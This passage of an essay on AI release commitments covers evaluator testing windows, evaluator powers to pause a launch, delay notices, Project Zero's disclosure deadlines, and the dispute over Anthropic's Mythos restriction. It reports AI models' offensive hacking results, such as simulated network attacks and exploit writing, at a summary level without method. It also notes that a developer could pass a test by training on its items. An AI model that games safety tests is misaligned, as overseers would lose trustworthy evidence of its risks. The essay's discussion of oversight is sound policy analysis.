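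A developer can avoid both problems by counting the time to launch from the day it delivers a nearly final model. Suppose it promises evaluators 20 business days and reserves another five for its response. If it delivers the model a week late, the earliest launch date also moves back a week, so the developer can't make up lost time by shortening the tests. The US government's voluntary window of up to 30 days could work similarly, although a developer would still need to let other evaluators work during it or add time for them afterwards.

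### Should evaluators be able to trigger a delay?

Outside evaluators can currently do little more than advise, usually, and their power to warn the public is also limited. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but it cautioned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

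A power to delay a launch would help most shortly before an expensive one, when the developer's incentives are worst. It would also encourage developers to hand models over early, since handing them over late would make a delay more likely.

Evaluators make mistakes. Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 concerned a version that Anthropic says was faulty, and AISI misconfigured its network. METR's estimates for Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours. Evaluators also see only part of the evidence, and they might be too cautious because people would blame them for a disaster but not for the benefits lost during a delay. Giving an evaluator an unlimited veto would transfer the decision to a group that is no more accountable to the public than the developer.

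A short pause, of perhaps 10 business days, would be easier to justify. An evaluator could require one if it could reproduce a serious safeguard failure, if the developer had substantially changed the model after testing, or if the developer had not provided promised access. During the pause, the developer would have to fix the problem or explain why it was less serious than it looked. It could then launch, but the evaluator could publish its disagreement, leaving out details that might help attackers.

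The first condition might have applied to GPT-6.2 Astra on 30 October, but OpenAI fixed the weakness without missing its launch date. METR could have asked for more time with GPT-4.5 if OpenAI had promised to give it the final version. Evaluators would therefore rarely use this power if developers planned enough time for testing. The power would also need a safeguard against developers choosing their own evaluators, since they could avoid those most likely to call for a pause. A government institute or an industry-wide body could assign evaluators instead.

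## How should a developer word a release commitment, and how should it break one?

A developer should promise a release window instead of a specific day, name the tests the model has to pass first, and say who can postpone the release. If it postpones, it should publish what it found, what result would end the delay, and when it will next report. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has enforced a public deadline for more than a decade while allowing only a few kinds of exception. Its record suggests a deadline can stay credible if the exceptions are narrow and the public can count them.

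### Two ways to announce the same model

Here is an invented example of a weak announcement:

> Model X, our most capable model ever, arrives for every subscriber on 1 June. Join an annual plan today and be first in line.

The same developer could have written:

> We expect to release Model X to subscribers between 1 June and 31 July. It must first pass our tests for hacking and biological misuse, and we published the pass marks today. An outside institute will also have 20 business days with a nearly final version. Our head of safety can postpone the release by up to 30 days without anyone's approval, and our board can postpone it for longer. If either does, we will explain why within two business days. We will not sell plans that include Model X until it has passed.

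Suppose the developer's staff think the model has a 50% chance of being ready by 1 June and a 95% chance by 31 July. If the developer commits to a 1 June release, it is as likely to miss the date as to meet it. Committing to a release in June or July reduces the chance of missing to 1 in 20. A two-month window is less useful to a business that needs to schedule a switch to the new model, but the developer can name an exact day once the model has passed its safety tests.

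Naming the tests matters more than allowing a longer period. Without them, any delay breaks the promise, and customers have only the developer's word for the reason. When the announcement makes release depend on named tests, a delay after a failed test is what the developer said it would do. If the developer postpones a model that passed every test, customers can see that something else went wrong.

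Publishing the pass marks early also makes it harder to loosen them in late May. The developer should still be able to correct a faulty test, provided it publishes the correction and the reason. Some results can't be scored against a pass mark. The strongest evidence about Astra came from experts watching it attack real software, and for that kind of test the developer can only name in the announcement who will judge the result.

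Someone other than the person who announced the date should also have the power to postpone the release, since the person who announced it has the most to lose by changing it. A head of safety whom the chief executive can dismiss is not fully independent either, so the example lets the board order a longer delay. Neither the head of safety nor the board can use this power to bring a release forward.

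The last sentence of the strong announcement costs the developer some early sales, but it avoids the problem Apple created by selling phones with an unfinished version of Siri. The developer can still describe the model publicly, as long as it doesn't charge for the model.

Anthropic's April wording for Mythos, which the software developer Willison quotes, fell between these examples. It set no date that Anthropic could miss, but its only condition, to "make progress" on safeguards, was one that nobody could check. In June Anthropic said it was working on a programme to give more vetted users access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, said there was no clear timeline, which was better than inventing a date.

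### How Project Zero's deadline works

When Project Zero finds a flaw in a company's software, it tells the company privately and starts a 90-day clock. What happens next depends on when the company releases a fix, as Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* explains:

| Situation | When Project Zero publishes the technical details |
|---|---|
| The company releases a fix within 90 days | 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it |
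| The company needs up to 14 more days and asks for them | Day 120, if Project Zero agrees |
| The company will not have a fix by day 104 | Day 90, with no fix available |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | The 90 days become 7, with up to 3 extra days |

Google's researchers had previously let software makers choose the date. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019).

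The 14-day grace period followed a public argument. Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy* describes how Project Zero published a flaw in Microsoft's software when Microsoft reportedly needed two more days to release a fix. Google (2015) then offered extra time to companies that named a specific release day before the deadline expired, and reserved the right to move deadlines in "extreme circumstances".

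Project Zero rarely uses that broader exception. It had extended its deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, or about 0.5%, and it lists all ten publicly. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in processors, which it kept private for 216 days.

This grace period hasn't turned into the real deadline, though that could easily have happened. Between February 2015 and July 2025, software makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. They missed the extended deadline for the other 60, about 3%. If they had started planning for day 104, they would have fixed far more than 12% of the flaws in those last two weeks. The share was similar in 2021, at 14%, and only one flaw missed its deadline that year, according to Schoen (2022).

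Google Project Zero credits its disclosure deadline with speeding up fixes, and reports that one company's responses became 40% faster over seven years. Project Zero had no comparison group, so some companies might have improved without the deadline.

Project Zero has also applied the rule to Google itself. On 3 November 2026, its *Reporting Transparency* listed six unfixed flaws that were past their deadline, five of them in Google's Pixel phones or Android. Two of those had gone unfixed for 231 days. A public deadline evidently doesn't guarantee that the work gets done, but it lets anyone see when the work hasn't been done.

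If a model is still dangerous when the developer's last extension expires, the release date should lapse and the model should stay unreleased. Project Zero, by contrast, publishes a software flaw that is still unfixed at its deadline, because it thinks a few such disclosures barely help attackers, who would need to do much more work to build a reliable attack. An AI developer can't assume that releasing a dangerous model would help attackers so little.

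Project Zero sets deadlines for other companies and gains little by extending them. But a developer benefits directly from extending its own deadline, which is a good reason to let an outside evaluator confirm that a long extension is needed.

### What software makers complained about

In 2020, Project Zero published details on day 90 even if the fix had come out the day before. Software makers objected that attackers could read the details before most users had updated, so Willis (2021) announced the extra 30 days. Willis also said Project Zero would probably shorten the periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022. The current policy still uses 90 and 30, but Project Zero broke no promise, because Willis had only called the change likely.

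In July 2025 Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero tells the public about each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the software maker. Project Zero names the maker, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. The aim is to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products, since they also have to ship the fix. Willis acknowledged that other software makers might get "unwelcome noise and attention" for flaws that only they could fix. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security expert Schneier (2025) wrote that he had "mixed feelings" about the policy.

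Volunteers who maintain FFmpeg, a free tool for processing video, were angrier. Google's AI system Big Sleep had found a flaw in the code that plays video from a 1995 game, Rebel Assault II. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the maintainers called the report "CVE slop" (CVE numbers identify software flaws). They asked why rich companies searched volunteers' code for flaws without providing fixes. TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* adds that many open-source developers say they lack the resources to meet these deadlines.

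The reports had already affected FFmpeg's own release schedule. In *fuzzer and security issues*, written in August 2025, FFmpeg developer Michael (2025) counted 17 open security flaws and wrote that the continuous stream of them was one reason version 8.0 was late.

Google's deadline speeds up work only if someone has time to do it. An AI developer that promises to resolve any safety problem within 30 days likewise needs enough safety staff, or the team will have to choose between a superficial fix and a missed deadline.

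The 2025 trial also suggests that a release commitment could usefully include a promise to tell customers within a week when a serious safety question arises about an announced model, even if the developer doesn't yet know the answer. Some of these warnings would turn out to be unnecessary, but customers would have longer to prepare for a delay.

### What a delay notice should contain

A good notice tells people what the developer found, what it will do about it, what result would end the delay, when the next update will come, and what customers can expect meanwhile. OpenAI published two notices about Astra in August 2026, and both were much better on the work than on how it would end:

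| | 7 August | 18 August |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI found | Astra might have Critical hacking ability; no test scores | The same finding, plus lessons from the Hugging Face accident |
| What work it would do | Isolate test systems, restrict network access and monitor Astra | Move paused work to more secure systems, starting with safety research |
| What would end the delay | Safeguards suitable for such a model, with no measurable standard | For the largest training run, "more evidence of alignment", with no amount stated |
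| Next update | No date | A technical report on the accident "in the coming weeks" |
| What customers could expect | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

The last row is excusable, because OpenAI had not given Astra a launch date or sold access to it. The missing standard is more serious, because when OpenAI released Astra in September, outsiders could read the test results but had no August target to compare them with.

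Suppose the developer in the earlier example finds a problem with Model X. It could write:

> We are postponing Model X, which we had expected to release by 31 July. In our tests, it completed 6 of 20 simulated attacks on a company network with its safeguards on. To pass, it must complete no more than 1. An outside institute repeated the test, and the model failed again. We are strengthening the safeguards and will release the model when it passes a new version of the test and the institute confirms the result. We will report again on 5 August, even if we have nothing new to say. Model W will remain available at its current price, and annual subscribers can cancel and get a refund for their unused months.

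The new version of the test prevents the developer from passing just by training the model to handle the 20 attacks it has already seen. The fixed date for an update prevents a delay from becoming an unannounced cancellation. If the developer doesn't yet know what standard would be safe, it can give a date by which it will set one.

The notice gives a score without explaining how any attack worked. Willis similarly describes Project Zero's early warnings as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". A developer can usually publish the kind of danger, the threshold involved and whether models already on sale share the problem. It should hold back working prompts, attack code and unfixed flaws. If even a general description could help attackers, perhaps by pointing them to a weakness in a live model, the developer can give the details to evaluators and publish them after the fix.

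The developer should also postpone the old model's retirement, because a business that was about to switch from it may need it for several more months, and a refund wouldn't meet that need.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. "We are delaying this model for safety" is cheap talk, because a developer can say it whether its model is dangerous or just unfinished. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to mislead anyone, but a developer that is embarrassed about missing a date does have a reason.

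A costly signal is an action that would be much harder for someone whose claim was false. The economist Michael Spence gave the standard example in 1973. If able people find it easier to earn a degree, employers can learn something from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful.

Suppose 100 developers delay a model, 20 because of a serious danger and 80 for ordinary reasons. All 20 with dangerous models blame safety, and so do 40 of the others. Only a third of the safety explanations are then true. Now suppose customers believe the explanation only if an outside evaluator has confirmed that the model failed a test. If 16 of the 20 can meet that condition but only 4 of the 80 can, 80% of the confirmed explanations are true. But customers would not believe the other four developers with dangerous models, who perhaps couldn't safely share their evidence.

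Giving up revenue is a costly signal that a delay is about safety only if the developer could have launched. A developer whose model doesn't work yet loses the same sales whatever explanation it gives, so it loses nothing more by blaming safety. To establish that a delay is about safety, an evaluator therefore has to confirm both that the model failed a safety test and that it was otherwise ready to release.

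### Was the Mythos restriction marketing?

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to judge a developer's motives. Two weeks after the announcement, Sam Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that it was "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb and then offers its potential victims a shelter for $100 million. He also said that some people use safety as an excuse to keep AI to a small group, and that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

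The comparison left out that Anthropic had offered participants up to $100 million of free use before charging them. OpenAI was also planning something similar. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 April, before Altman's remarks, that OpenAI was preparing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners.

On 30 April, TechCrunch's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too* (2026) reported that OpenAI would initially offer GPT-5.5-Cyber only to "critical cyber defenders". The Machine Herald's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026) reported that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the ordinary GPT-5.5 completed a full simulated attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos did so in three of ten. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model was better.

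Altman's position was partly consistent, since OpenAI had restricted only the version that refused less, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public altogether. But OpenAI limited its own sales because of the danger, even though it had a commercial interest in dismissing it. Its decision to do so is stronger evidence for the danger than Altman's remarks are against it.

Anthropic said it had restricted Mythos purely for safety. The columnist Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that some sceptics suspected the company lacked the computing capacity to serve more customers. A shortage would explain a small launch, but not why Anthropic chose organisations that maintain important software, unless it simply preferred prestigious customers. Safety and a shortage could both have played a part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,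 has said that withholding the model hurt the company commercially, which would be true only if it had the capacity to sell more.

The public release of Fable 5 in June revived the argument. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Marcus called the pattern "Scare, hype, release" and traced it to GPT-2, some of whose creators later founded Anthropic. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, in the technology newsletter Stratechery, asked why Anthropic would release Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, but found the company's actions understandable.

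Anthropic could reasonably answer that Fable 5 had the safeguards it had said wider access would depend on. Axios reported Anthropic's finding that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an attack using a known flaw in the core of Windows. Willison, who doesn't work for Anthropic, had considered the risks credible and the extra time for defenders a reasonable trade-off. But Anthropic could have answered Marcus more convincingly with a test published in April.

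### Four checks on a developer's explanation

Outsiders can compare what a developer says with its published results, other people's findings, its earlier explanations and the sales it gave up:

| Check | Mythos Preview | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | A 244-page model card with the announcement | No scores in the first notice, but detailed results by the September launch |
| Outside confirmation | Mozilla's fixes and the UK institute's tests | Irregular's tests, and later the UK institute's |
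| Consistent reasons | Safety throughout, although sceptics suspected a shortage of capacity | Safety for the delay; safety and capacity for the staged launch |
| Revenue given up | Nine weeks of wider sales, if Anthropic could have served more customers | Unknown, because OpenAI had set no launch date |

The model card was the first that Anthropic had published without selling the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Publishing results lets other people look for mistakes in them, but a developer can still choose which results to publish. Outside confirmation is stronger if the evaluator can publish findings the developer dislikes.

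Consistency is the weakest of the four checks, because a company can easily repeat a false explanation. An honest developer's reasons can also change when it solves one problem and finds another, as may have happened with gpt-oss. The developer should then say that its reason has changed, or it will be as hard to believe as OpenAI was about the adult mode.

### When delays keep happening

If a developer uses its safety clause too often, people can't rely on its release dates. If it postpones half its launches, an announced date has only an even chance of being met. Four rules, partly borrowed from Project Zero, would make this less likely.

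1. A short extension should have a fixed maximum length, and the developer should ask for it only if it can name a new date. If it can't, it should withdraw the date completely.
2. The same problem should not restart the clock. When Project Zero finds a variant of a flaw it has already reported, the software maker gets no new deadline, as Willis explains. A developer that postpones a model twice because of the same weakness should likewise count both periods as one delay.
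3. A second extension should need confirmation from an outside evaluator. If the evaluator disagrees that there is a safety problem, the developer can still delay, but it should not describe the delay as a safety measure.
4. The developer should keep a public list of every date it has announced, when it actually released the model, and why the two differed.

The list needs reasons because readers could learn little from the numbers alone. Project Zero has handled more than 2,000 flaws, so its rate of exceptions is reliable. But a developer that has postponed 2 of its last 12 launches might have a long-run postponement rate anywhere from about 2% to 48%, at the 95% confidence level.

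Counting delays could also tempt a developer to launch a model it should hold back, to protect its record. The list should therefore mark which delays an outside evaluator confirmed, and include every model that the developer released on time but later had to restrict or withdraw for safety.
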